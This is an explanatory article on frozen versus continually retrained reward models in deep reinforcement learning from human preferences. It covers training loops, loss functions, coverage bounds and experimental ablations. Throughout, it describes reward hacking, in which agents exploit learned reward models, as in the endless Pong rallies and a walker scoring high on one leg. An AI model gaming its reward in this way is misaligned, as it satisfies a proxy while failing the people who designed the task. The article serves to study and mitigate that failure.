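# Frozen versus continually retrained reward models in deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

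## How a reward model is trained from preferences, and what freezing it means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game or the joint angles of a simulated robot, and picks an action according to its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions. The environment then returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

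All this assumes that someone can write down the reward, and for many tasks nobody can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where a simple formula over its sensor readings will often reward behavior that nobody wanted. In the paper's method, people instead compare short clips of the agent's behavior, a second neural network called the reward model learns to predict reward from those comparisons, and the agent trains on the predictions.

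A frozen reward model receives no further updates while an agent trains on it. Researchers keep refitting a continually retrained reward model during training, on labels that include clips from the current policy. The choice matters because the agent's policy changes as it learns and reaches states that no labeled clip showed, which is called distribution shift. The reward model has to extrapolate on those states. An agent that maximizes the extrapolated reward may end up reward hacking, which means raising its predicted reward through behavior that leaves the true reward (the one the designers care about, such as the game score) flat or lower. The same choice applies to a cost model, a network that predicts how unsafe a state or action is. A constrained agent has to keep the total predicted cost under a limit while it pursues reward.

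### The training loop

When Christiano and colleagues published their work in 2017, other systems had already learned from comparisons, but most handled small problems or relied on features that researchers had coded by hand. Christiano and colleagues made the method work with deep networks, on Atari games and on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", the policy acts in the environment, and software cuts short clips from the recordings. Clips last 25 time steps (1.7 seconds) in the Atari games and 1.5 seconds for the robots. The software sends pairs of clips to a labeler, who picks the better one, calls a tie, or marks the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the software discards it. The reward model then trains on all the comparisons collected so far. The policy trains on the reward model's latest output, which changes its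 behavior, and the next clips come from this new behavior. In practice, these processes run at the same time.

The first comparisons, 500 in Atari and a quarter of the total in the robot tasks, use clips from an untrained policy. After that, labels arrive less often as training goes on. In Atari, the reward model trains only on the most recent 3,000 labels, so that older behavior does not outweigh newer behavior. Contractors did most of the human labeling and averaged three to five seconds per query. Their Atari instructions were to pick the clip in which better things happen and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. Each label is therefore a judgment about the clip alone, as the fitting procedure assumes.

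To choose which pairs to show people, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, drew ten candidate pairs for each pair they would show, and kept the ones on which the models disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found no improvement from this method in their games and went back to choosing pairs uniformly at random.

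### From comparisons to numbers

Labelers give comparisons, while the agent needs a number at every step. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests; the Elo ratings of chess players work in much the same way. Write σ¹ and σ² for the two clips and r̂ for the reward model. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip, and the probability that the labeler prefers σ¹ is

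$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where o and a are the observation and action at each time step. (In the Atari experiments the model takes only observations.)

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2.0 for the first clip and 1.0 for the second. The formula gives 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718), or 0.731. Sums of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Adding a constant to every step's reward therefore doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. Christiano and colleagues rescale the model's output to zero mean and a fixed standard deviation before the agent trains on it.

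Fitting the model means making the labelers' actual answers as probable as possible. The measure is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{D} \Big( \mu_1 \log p + \mu_2 \log (1 - p) \Big)$$

D is the set of labeled pairs, p is the Bradley-Terry probability that the labeler prefers the first clip, and (μ₁, μ₂) records the answer: (1, 0) if the labeler chose the first clip, (0, 1) for the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the example, a vote for the first clip adds −ln 0.731 = 0.313 to the loss. A vote for the second adds −ln 0.269 = 1.313, and training then raises the second clip's rewards and lowers the first's. A tie adds 0.813, and training moves the two sums closer together.

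People also make mistakes on easy questions, and under the plain formula a single mistake can add a lot to the loss. If the two sums differ by 10, the formula gives the "wrong" answer a probability of about 0.00005, so one careless click adds 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random. The probability in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708, no probability can exceed 0.95, and the careless click adds only about 3 to the loss.

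The loss sums only over labeled pairs, so two reward models that agree on every labeled clip have the same loss, however much they differ on states outside those clips.

### Synthetic labelers and the hidden score

To find out whether an agent is exploiting its reward model, researchers need a separate measure of the agent's performance. Atari games have a score, and the MuJoCo tasks come with reward formulas. Experimenters can hide this true reward from the agent and keep it for evaluation. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, divides the agent's average true return by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so 1.0 means the two agents perform equally well.

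To hide the reward, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score, along with the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Ending an episode whenever the robot falls over would also reveal information about the task, so they replaced that ending with a penalty that the agent has to learn from the labels. In Atari, they withheld the signals for lost lives and finished games.

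The true reward can also be used to label comparisons. A synthetic labeler is a program that adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. It labels clips without delay or fatigue, and Ibarz and colleagues used one in most of their experiments. In studying freezing, it is mainly useful for diagnosing poor results. When an agent trained on human labels scores badly, Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes: the reward model fits the data poorly, the agent fails to maximize the predicted reward, the labelers make mistakes, or the labelers want something other than points. A perfect synthetic labeler removes the last two.

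Some synthetic labelers are imperfect, and the differences between them are easy to miss when comparing papers. If the true rewards in two clips sum to 2.0 and 1.0, the ideal labeler in B-Pref always picks the first clip. A "stochastic" labeler picks it with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, which is 73.1% here. A "mistake" labeler flips 10% of its answers, so it picks the first clip 90% of the time. Other variants give more weight to the end of a clip, skip pairs in which neither clip earns enough reward, or call a tie when the sums are close. The two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with correct labels but often poorly with wrong ones.

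The "true" reward can also differ from what people want. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated walker directly on its benchmark's own reward, and it learned to earn maximum scores while walking on one leg, which most people would call a hack. These experiments measure faithfulness to a known formula, which is enough to compare frozen with retrained reward models but is narrower than doing what people want.

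### Three experiments that go by the name of freezing

Researchers have frozen reward models in three different ways, and the results do not mean the same thing.

The simplest way to freeze a reward model is to gather all the labels at the start. Christiano and colleagues did this in their "no online queries" ablation (an ablation is a run that removes one component of the method). The reward model learns from clips of early, clumsy play and must then score whatever the agent does later. If the agent fails, the experiment shows that early labels are not enough. The frozen model had about as many labels as the retrained one, but they all came from a narrow range of behavior, so the failure doesn't quite show that freezing itself is harmful.

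Training a new agent on a finished, frozen reward model removes that handicap. Ibarz and colleagues ran the full loop to its end, froze the reward model from the best run in each game, and trained a new agent on it. By then the reward model had learned from labels on good play as well as bad. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) calls the agent that trained alongside the reward model the sampler, and the new, randomly initialized agent that trains on the frozen model the relearner.

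The relearner's true return shows whether the final reward model can train a new agent, which the sampler's true return cannot show. While the sampler trains, each batch of labels corrects the reward model around the states the sampler is visiting, so the sampler may do well even if no single version of the model was ever right about the whole task. The relearner trains only on the final version. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward model cannot train a new agent, the method has learned a policy and not a reward function. They concede that this may be no problem for someone who only wants a policy that works in the training environment, since that person can keep the sampler and discard the reward model.

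The result of a retraining test also depends on how long the new policy trains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a test in which new policies did well at first, but in a glucose-monitoring task performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the reward learning had used. Passing the test therefore shows only that the reward model works for the number of steps tested.

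The remaining design stops collecting labels partway through training and lets the same agent continue. Papers often use it without comment because it follows from having a fixed label budget. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that with fewer queries the experimenters "stop asking for human preferences earlier in the middle of training", and it measures success at the end. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues trained simulated walkers for 500,000 steps with ten rounds of labels. The last round came at step 190,000, so the final 62% of the run had no new labels.

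This is probably the mildest form of freezing, because the agent has often become fairly competent by the time the labels stop, and the states it reaches next tend to be close to ones labelers have already judged. A good final score shows that the reward model kept working on the states this one agent visited, but it is weak evidence that an agent could relearn the task from that model. A bad score is hard to interpret without a matching run in which the labels continue.

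### New labels versus new scores for old experience

Online labeling means collecting new labels on what the current policy does, which collecting labels during training does not guarantee. B-Pref, for instance, stores all of the agent's experience in one buffer and draws pairs from the whole of it, so a labeler late in training may be judging clips of behavior the agent abandoned long ago. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that queries chosen to improve the reward model overall may have little to do with the current policy, in which case they do little to help it learn.

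Reward recomputation resembles retraining, but it only rescores stored experience with the current reward model and needs no labeler. Whether it is useful depends on how the agent learns. On-policy algorithms update the policy from fresh experience and then discard it. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms because they tolerate a reward that keeps changing. Off-policy algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, so they need much less interaction with the environment. But each stored transition keeps the reward that the model gave it at the time. After a few refits, the buffer holds scores from several different reward models, and learning can become unstable.

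PEBBLE addresses this problem by rescoring the entire replay buffer with the newest reward model after every update. Lee and colleagues found that this step alone significantly improved performance on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk from 1,400 labels. Three years earlier, Ibarz and colleagues had avoided the problem by leaving rewards out of the buffer and using the reward model to compute them from the stored observations, but PEBBLE made recomputation a standard step for agents that learn from stored experience. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, identify the computation that rescoring requires as the method's main limitation. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, also rescore all stored transitions at every update of a reward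 model for traffic lights, while a language model supplies new comparisons every 5,000 steps.

Rescoring the buffer is usually called "relabeling", a misleading name because no one labels anything. If the reward model overrates a behavior, rescoring gives that behavior the same inflated value throughout the buffer. Once the model is frozen and the buffer has its final scores, rescoring again changes nothing. An experiment must therefore stop the labels to test freezing. If it stops only the rescoring while labels keep coming in, it tests how well the learning algorithm copes with stale rewards.

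## Theory: why optimizing a fixed reward model makes its errors matter

Freezing a reward model does not change its accuracy on the clips it was trained on. Any harm from freezing comes from continuing to train the agent against the model.

Outside the labeled clips, the reward model overestimates reward in some states and underestimates it in others. Training moves the policy toward behavior with high predicted reward. Some of that behavior is good, but among behaviors that no labeler has judged, those with the highest predictions also tend to be the most overestimated, so optimizing predicted reward also favors overestimates.

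Suppose a hundred unlabeled behaviors are all worth exactly 0, and the reward model's error on each is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average about 0 across the hundred behaviors, but the highest prediction is expected to be about 2.5, all of it error. If the search covers 10,000 such behaviors, the expected error in the highest prediction rises to about 3.9, even though the model is the same.

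Underestimates do harm too, but differently. The agent avoids whatever the model underrates, so a good strategy may never get tried.

The problem is older than deep preference learning. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied planning with a learned dynamics model, which predicts the state that follows each action. They point out that such a model can make states with little training data look much better than they are. The planner then chooses a policy that leads to those states, where the model is least reliable.

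### How far the training error can grow

Let x stand for a state and an action. Write μ(x) for the share of the labeled data that x makes up, and d_π(x) for the share of its time that a policy π spends on x. The model's average error on the labeled data is ε = Σ μ(x)|r̂(x) − r(x)|, where r is the true reward. Under the policy's own behavior, the average error is

$$\sum_x d_\pi(x)\,|\hat r(x)-r(x)| = \sum_x \frac{d_\pi(x)}{\mu(x)}\,\mu(x)\,|\hat r(x)-r(x)| \;\le\; C_\pi\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_\pi=\max_x \frac{d_\pi(x)}{\mu(x)}$$

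The coverage coefficient, C_π, equals 1 if the policy behaves exactly like the labeled data, and it grows as the policy spends more time on behavior that is rare in that data. Suppose one kind of behavior makes up 0.1% of the labeled data and the model overrates it by 2 points. This mistake adds 0.002 to ε. If a policy spends half its time on this behavior, its coefficient is at least 500, and the same mistake adds a full point to its average error.

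The loss of true reward follows in one more step. Call the trained policy π̂ and the best policy π*, and let J be average true reward. Because π̂ maximizes predicted reward, its predicted reward is at least as high as that of π*. Its true reward can therefore fall short only by as much as the model overrates π̂ plus as much as it underrates π*:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;(C_{\hat\pi}+C_{\pi^*})\,\varepsilon$$

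The left-hand side is called the regret. Ross and Bagnell prove a bound of this form for learned dynamics, with an extra factor for the length of the task, and construct cases in which it holds with equality. C_π* is small if the labeled data include behavior like that of a good policy. C_π̂ depends on the behavior the agent will learn, which nobody knows while collecting the labels.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, derive a version of this bound for reward models fitted to preferences between language-model responses. Their ε is the mean squared error, and the regret is at most a constant times C√ε. C is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy within a certain Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the model that generated the labeled responses; KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The method they call online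 draws fresh responses from the current policy but scores them with a reward model fitted once, so the reward model is frozen in the sense used here. The fresh samples still help because they let training penalize drift from the starting model. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on stored comparisons and never samples from it, can fit those comparisons closely and still produce a model with infinite KL divergence from the starting model.

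The coverage coefficient becomes infinite if the policy does something that has no counterpart in the labeled data, since μ(x) is then zero, and even a tiny ε gives no guarantee. A limit on KL divergence prevents this but still allows very large values. Song and colleagues calculate that if the divergence is k and the policy produces some response with probability p, the ratio for that response can be as large as exp(k/p). With k = 1 and p = 0.1, that is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with no penalty for departing from the labeled clips.

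*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model with a small training error can, under distribution shift, lead to a policy with a large regret, as summarized in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025). To rank a bad behavior first, the model has to overrate it by at least the gap between its true reward and that of the best behavior, but this adds little to the average error if the bad behavior is rare in the labeled data. If the gap is 5 points and the behavior makes up less than 0.2% of the data, overrating it by that gap adds less than 0.01 to the average error.

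These are worst cases, so they don't prove that any particular frozen model will fail. For example, a network trained on points scored in the top half of a screen may well give the right reward for points scored in the bottom half.

### An invented example in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, a player scores when the opponent misses, and the first to 21 points wins. The true reward is +1 for each point the agent scores and −1 for each point it concedes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose all the labeled clips come from an untrained agent. They show hundreds of conceded points and almost no scored ones, and the fitted reward model predicts −1 for conceding and about 0 for scoring.

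Training on the labels does little to correct that 0. Suppose 4 of 1,000 comparisons pair a clip of a scored point with one in which nothing happens. If the model assigns scoring a reward of 0, the Bradley-Terry formula gives even odds, and each of these four labels adds 0.693 to the loss. With the correct reward of +1, each would add 0.313. The correct value would therefore lower the average loss by only 0.0015, which label noise or regularization (a penalty on large network weights) can easily outweigh.

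Over a long stretch of play, the model then ranks behavior like this:

| Behavior | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 2–21 | −21 | −19 |
| Wins 21–5 | −5 | +16 |
| Rallies without end | 0 | 0 |
| Wins 21–0 | 0 | +21 |

An agent that starts out losing will improve at first, because conceding fewer points raises both the predicted and the true reward. But the endless rally earns 5 more points of predicted reward than the 21–5 win, although its true reward is 16 points lower. Even a 21–0 win only ties with the rally, so the predicted reward gives the agent no incentive to score. Returning the ball forever is probably easier to learn than winning without conceding a point, so the rally is the likely outcome, and Christiano and colleagues did see such rallies in Pong. The predicted reward is wrong here because the labels, though all correct, cover too few cases.

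Now suppose labelers also judge clips of the rallying agent. Comparing two rally clips gives a tie, which adds no new information. But the agent still occasionally scores by accident, and each time a labeler picks a scored point over a rally, training raises s, the predicted reward for scoring. The 21–5 win has a predicted reward of 21s − 5, which exceeds the rally's 0 once s passes 5/21, or about 0.24, well short of 1. From then on training favors scoring, more scored points appear in the clips, and later labels push s higher.

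### Labels on the states the policy reaches

Imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions from demonstrations, has a similar problem and a well-known remedy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why a good copy can still perform badly. After one wrong action, the learner may reach a situation the expert never encountered, where it makes more mistakes. If the learner errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, and the penalty per step is at most 1, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that comes to 100, the penalty for failing at every step.

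Their algorithm is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In each round, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on these answers together with all the earlier data. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies exceeds the expert's total cost by little more than uTε. Here ε is the error rate on the states the learners visited, and u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. As long as mistakes are recoverable and u stays small, the extra cost grows in proportion to T rather than T².

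Continual retraining applies this idea to rewards. The labeler judges what the current policy does, so the labeled data change with the policy and C_π̂ stays small. The analogy is imperfect because a DAgger expert supplies the right action even if the learner has never taken it, while a labeler with two clips can only pick the better one. If both clips are bad, the good alternative is missing from the data.

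Ross and Bagnell's work on learned dynamics is a closer match, since they also optimize a policy against a learned model. In each round of their version of DAgger, half of the new data come from running the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert. The bound for this method no longer contains C_π̂, but it still contains C_π*, so the data must include behavior like that of a good policy.

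Ross and Bagnell tested DAgger on a simulated helicopter. In the hovering task, a controller planned from a single batch of data did well with only one of the three data sources they tried, and which one depended on the conditions. DAgger performed well with all three. A third method used expert data in the first round and only data from its own policies afterwards. It improved on its first controller and then stalled, which Ross and Bagnell attributed to a lack of exploration. This suggests that labels on current behavior alone may not be enough for preference learning. The comparison is limited because the simulator supplied correct data without labeling effort, and labeler mistakes played no part.

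Retraining also makes failure easier to notice. According to Ross and Bagnell, either DAgger finds a good policy or no model of the chosen type fits the combined data, and an experimenter can measure a bad fit. A batch method, however, can fit its data almost perfectly and still produce a bad controller.

### What has to hold for new labels to help

New labels can correct an exploit only if it appears in the clips that labelers see. If it occurs in 1% of the agent's clips, a batch of 100 randomly drawn pairs of clips has a 13% chance of not including it. If it occurs in 0.1%, that chance rises to 82%. An exploit that the agent has fully adopted is in nearly every clip, so labelers can easily catch it if labels are still being collected. Because Christiano and colleagues halved the labeling rate with each doubling of training time, an exploit that emerged late got less scrutiny.

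The labeler also has to recognize the exploit. A 1.7-second clip from an endless rally looks like competent play, and the labeler can see the problem only by comparing it with a clip in which the agent scores. If the labeler mistakes a bad behavior for a good one, the new labels favor it and retraining makes the error worse. A synthetic labeler can't make this mistake, but its labels also ignore anything that happens outside the clip.

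Labelers can prefer better behavior only if it appears in the comparisons they see. If the Pong agent never scores, even by accident, no labeler can prefer a scored point to a rally, and more labels will not help. Expert demonstrations can supply the missing behavior. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) analyzes an agent that first imitates an expert and then learns from online preferences. For a fixed number of online rounds, the paper's bound on the agent's total regret shrinks toward zero as the number of demonstrations grows. The proof assumes that the learner already knows which features of behavior determine the preferences, but a deep reward model has to find those features from the labels.

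Correcting the reward model doesn't help if the policy can no longer change. An agent that has settled completely on rallying never tries anything that the new rewards could reinforce. In Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 epochs before the agent began to learn, to lower the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from an untrained model. For the robots, they adjusted a bonus that keeps the agent's actions varied, because the learning algorithm can explore too little when the reward keeps changing.

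### When no version of the reward model is right everywhere

Enough labels in the right places would remove the errors described so far, but not those in a case that Ackermann and colleagues consider. Their reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the labeler's true reward. Fitting it therefore produces a compromise, and the best compromise depends on which behavior the labels cover. Unlimited labels on the initial policy's behavior would produce the best compromise for that behavior, which is generally the wrong one for a later policy. Training against this frozen model is thus inconsistent, in the sense that even unlimited labels and unlimited training may not lead to the best policy. If the model could represent the true reward and the labels covered everything the policy might do, enough labels would make the frozen model correct and freezing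 would be harmless.

In another invented example, an agent picks a number x, and the true reward is 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1 and turns negative beyond x = 2. The reward model can only be a straight line. Labels on choices around 0 give a line with a slope of about 2, so an agent that trains on the frozen model picks ever larger numbers, passes the peak and ends up with a negative true reward. Retraining on labels for choices around 1 would give a slope of about 0, so the agent would stop there. Retraining succeeds even though no straight line matches the true reward everywhere. However, a new agent that started at 0 would learn nothing from the final model, because its line is flat.

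Collecting new labels is the direct way to change which responses the reward model fits best. Ackermann and colleagues propose an alternative, off-policy corrected reward modeling, which reuses the old labels and changes how much each one counts. With a language model, we can compute how likely any response is under the current policy and under the initial one. If the current policy is three times as likely as the initial one to produce one response in a pair and twice as likely to produce the other, that pair gets a weight of 6 in the loss. The reward model then trains again on the weighted pairs, without new labels or new samples.

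However, reweighting depends on coverage. The error bound for the reweighted model grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight becomes ten times as big, keeping the same bound takes about a hundred times as many labels. Ackermann and colleagues also note that the correction doesn't guarantee an optimal policy.

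They first tried the method on a toy problem with a reward model of only four hidden units. With the original reward model, the agent's true reward rose and then fell, while reweighted refits brought the agent close to the optimum in three rounds. They then trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. With a frozen reward model, a language model with one billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, averaged over three runs. Two reweighted refits raised this to 73.6%. A larger reward model, rather than people, labeled the training pairs and judged the results. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model, did the labeling and judging instead, the refits raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

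The reweighting accounts for only part of these gains. With each refit, Ackermann and colleagues also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy instead of the initial one. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% with the original reward model, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without any refit. The weights were also much closer to equal than the theory prescribes. To keep a few extreme pairs from dominating, the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. None of the baselines collected fresh labels from the judge, so the experiments don't show how much of the benefit of online labeling the method recovers.

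The method would be difficult to apply to Atari. Ackermann and colleagues treat a whole response as a single action with a known probability, but the probability of a game clip depends on everything the agent did to reach that point. Reweighting also cannot make up for behavior missing from the old clips, and an untrained Pong agent's clips contain almost no skilled play.

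## Experiments with labels gathered only at the start

In their 2017 "no online queries" ablation, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on labels gathered before the agent began to learn. These runs performed poorly, and the paper concludes that feedback has to continue while the agent trains. But the poor results could be due to either the timing of the labels or the narrow range of play they covered.

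### What the start-only runs changed

Christiano and colleagues compared the start-only runs with their full method, which collects labels throughout training. In their other ablations, they chose pairs of clips at random, used one reward model instead of three, dropped the penalty on large network weights, replaced clips with single time steps (for the robots only), or fitted the model to each clip's true total reward instead of to comparisons. A synthetic labeler answered the queries in all these runs, so labeling mistakes cannot explain the differences between them.

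Each run had 700 labels on the eight robot tasks and 5,500 on the seven Atari games. The published curves average five runs for each robot task and three for each Atari game. According to an appendix, though, "pretraining" in the Atari ablations had 5,000 labels, which most likely refers to the start-only runs. Having 9% fewer labels probably made little difference, at least in BeamRider and Pong, where the full method matches or comes close to ordinary reinforcement learning with only 3,300 labels.

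However, the labels came from very different play. In the robot tasks, the full method takes 175 of its 700 labels from an untrained policy and the other 525 from the agent as it learns, while the start-only model takes all 700 from untrained play. In Atari, newer labels replace the full method's 500 early ones, so its training data contain no untrained play by the end of a run. The start-only model trains only on untrained play.

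The paper does not specify whether the reward network that received labels only at the start kept training on them while the agent trained. If it did, its predictions may have drifted a little, but it still received no new information about the agent's behavior.

### How far the runs fell behind

Christiano and colleagues plot the results as learning curves and give no final scores. Their discussion calls the start-only performance poor without ranking the tasks, and the only game it describes is Pong. What the text does give, task by task, is how well the full method does with synthetic labels, and this limits how far a start-only run could fall behind:

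| Task | Full method compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | Nearly as good with 700 labels |
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Eventually close, but slower to learn |
| SpaceInvaders, Breakout | Never equal, though the agent improves a lot |
| Enduro | Hard to learn with either |

In the robot tasks and Pong, a run with labels gathered only at the start could do much worse than one with labels gathered throughout training. Enduro is a poor test, because an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, and even agents trained on the true reward have trouble learning the game. A small gap between the two runs in Enduro would be weak evidence in favor of early labels.

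### Endless rallies in Pong

In some start-only Pong runs, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It kept the ball in play for extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Since the agents received no signal when a game ended, a rally could go on indefinitely without reducing the predicted reward.

A rally keeps the score level, so the agent's true reward doesn't collapse, and the failure would be easy to miss in an average across runs. If one of three runs settled into a rally at 0 and the other two won 21–0, the average score would be 14, which could be mistaken for slightly slower learning.

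Christiano and colleagues attribute the rallies to changes in the "occupancy distribution", the share of time the policy spends in each state. They argue that because this distribution shifted during training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent then maximized that part. In Pong, the missing part would be the reward for scoring.

The other runs make this explanation more likely. With labels gathered throughout training, the same learning algorithm does nearly as well in Pong as it does with the true reward, so it can learn to win when the reward favors winning. The synthetic labeler also makes no mistakes, so the reward model probably caused the failure. The paper does not report what reward the start-only model predicted for clips of scored points, which would have been a direct check.

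The NeurIPS version of the paper by Christiano and colleagues describes the rallies but omits the explanation about occupancy. Both versions conclude from the rallies that, in general, human feedback "needs to be intertwined" with reinforcement learning rather than "provided statically".

### Timing or coverage?

Poor coverage, rather than timing, could also explain the failure. Clips of an untrained Pong player teach a reward model little about scoring, no matter when labelers judge them. If the 5,000 early labels had instead covered play by beginners, average players and experts, the reward model might have learned both halves of the true reward before training began, and freezing it might have done no harm.

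Separating the two explanations would take at least four kinds of run, all with the same number of labels:

| Run | Whose play the clips show | When the reward model gets the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Start-only | An untrained agent's | Before training |
| Borrowed, all at once | Another agent's, from first attempts to skilled play | Before training |
| Borrowed, on schedule | Another agent's, from first attempts to skilled play | During training, in the original order |
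| Full method | The current agent's | During training |

If an agent trained with borrowed labels, taken from another agent's clips, did as well as the full method even when the reward model received them all at once, poor coverage would explain why labels gathered only at the start fail. If borrowed labels worked only when supplied gradually during training, timing itself would matter, perhaps because a reward that changes gradually trains a new agent better than one fitted to the whole range of play. If borrowed labels failed both ways, the labels would have to come from the current agent's own behavior, possibly because each agent exploits the reward model in a different way that another agent's clips would not show.

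In the retraining tests of Ibarz and colleagues and McKinney and colleagues, a new agent trains on a reward model that learned from another agent's whole history. These tests come close to the run that receives all its borrowed labels at once, but isolating the effect of timing would also require a run that receives the same labels on schedule. McKinney and colleagues also found that labels from a long run can cover mostly skilled play, which gives the reward model too little information about how an agent becomes skilled. Borrowed labels would therefore need to cover a balance of skill levels.

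Other work supports the coverage explanation indirectly. B-Pref notes that an agent acting at random reaches few kinds of states and does nothing coherent, so a labeler can teach it little. PEBBLE therefore starts with a phase in which the agent explores without any task reward and learns to produce varied behavior. The paper credits this phase, together with learning from stored experience, with significantly reducing the number of labels the method needs. The exploration phase improves the coverage of the early labels, but PEBBLE collects labels throughout training, so it does not test what happens when the early labels are the only ones. Labeling clips from the exploration phase and then freezing the reward model would test this with little extra work.

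*Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) removes timing from the problem. An agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, and the experimenter can reveal the reward for only some of the states in it. The recordings' coverage of the state space was a dominant factor in the quality of the final policy. Even recordings of a weak policy were enough for strong learning if they covered enough states and the method chose well which rewards to reveal. The paper also varied the share of the labels that went to randomly chosen states at the start, from 10% to 90%. Given enough labels, the method still ended up close to the best policy after a poor initial choice of states. In TwoRooms, a task where rewards are rare, a larger random batch even helped early on, because it was more likely to include the states where an episode ends. These labels are numerical rewards for single states, which carry more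 information than a preference between two clips, so the result applies only partly to preference learning.

### Varied clips, labeled before training

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to using an early batch of varied preference labels. For each of ten simulated environments, including six MuJoCo robots, Metz and colleagues trained four expert agents on the true reward and saved 20 checkpoints during training. They cut clips of up to 50 steps from the checkpoints' behavior, which covered a range of skill. A program then produced six types of feedback on 10,000 clips, including comparisons, ratings and demonstrations. They fitted a reward model to each type, froze it and trained a new agent on it.

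With at least some kinds of feedback, the new agents matched the experts in three environments. In others, such as Swimmer and Ant, they did significantly worse than agents trained on the true reward. Wide coverage therefore lets a frozen model succeed in some tasks but does not guarantee success.

Christiano and colleagues also used Swimmer and Ant, where their full method with 700 labels performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. The comparison is at best weak evidence that a few hundred labels on the agent's own behavior are more useful than thousands on the behavior of others, because the two studies used different learning algorithms, reward networks and versions of the tasks. Metz and colleagues ran no agents with online labels, and they list continuously updated reward models as future work.

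Across the tasks, Metz and colleagues found that a high correlation between predicted and true reward on held-out clips did not predict good performance, which makes a frozen reward model hard to judge before it is used. In the Ant task, the correlation was strong, yet the agent trained on the model's predictions fell short. In the Humanoid task, the correlation was lower and the agents did well. One possible reason is that the held-out clips, like the training data, showed the experts' behavior, while a new agent can visit states that the experts never reached.

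### Stopping the updates partway through

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compares frozen and retrained reward models in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the force on a joint. The paper mainly presents a method that uses no reward model and instead rewards an agent for behavior that a labeler prefers to the agent's own recent behavior. As a baseline, the researchers also trained agents on a reward model that was continually retrained, using comparisons drawn from everything the agent had stored so far. When they froze this model partway through training, performance declined consistently.

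The reward model had already learned from all of the agent's behavior up to the freeze, so this decline cannot come from labels that show only untrained play. A shortage of labels is also unlikely to be the cause. In the paper's main experiments with preferences based on true reward, the reward model used about 2.5 million comparisons per run, more than 3,000 times as many as Christiano and colleagues used for their robots. But the comparisons were between whole episodes, so each one gave less information about which moments in an episode were good.

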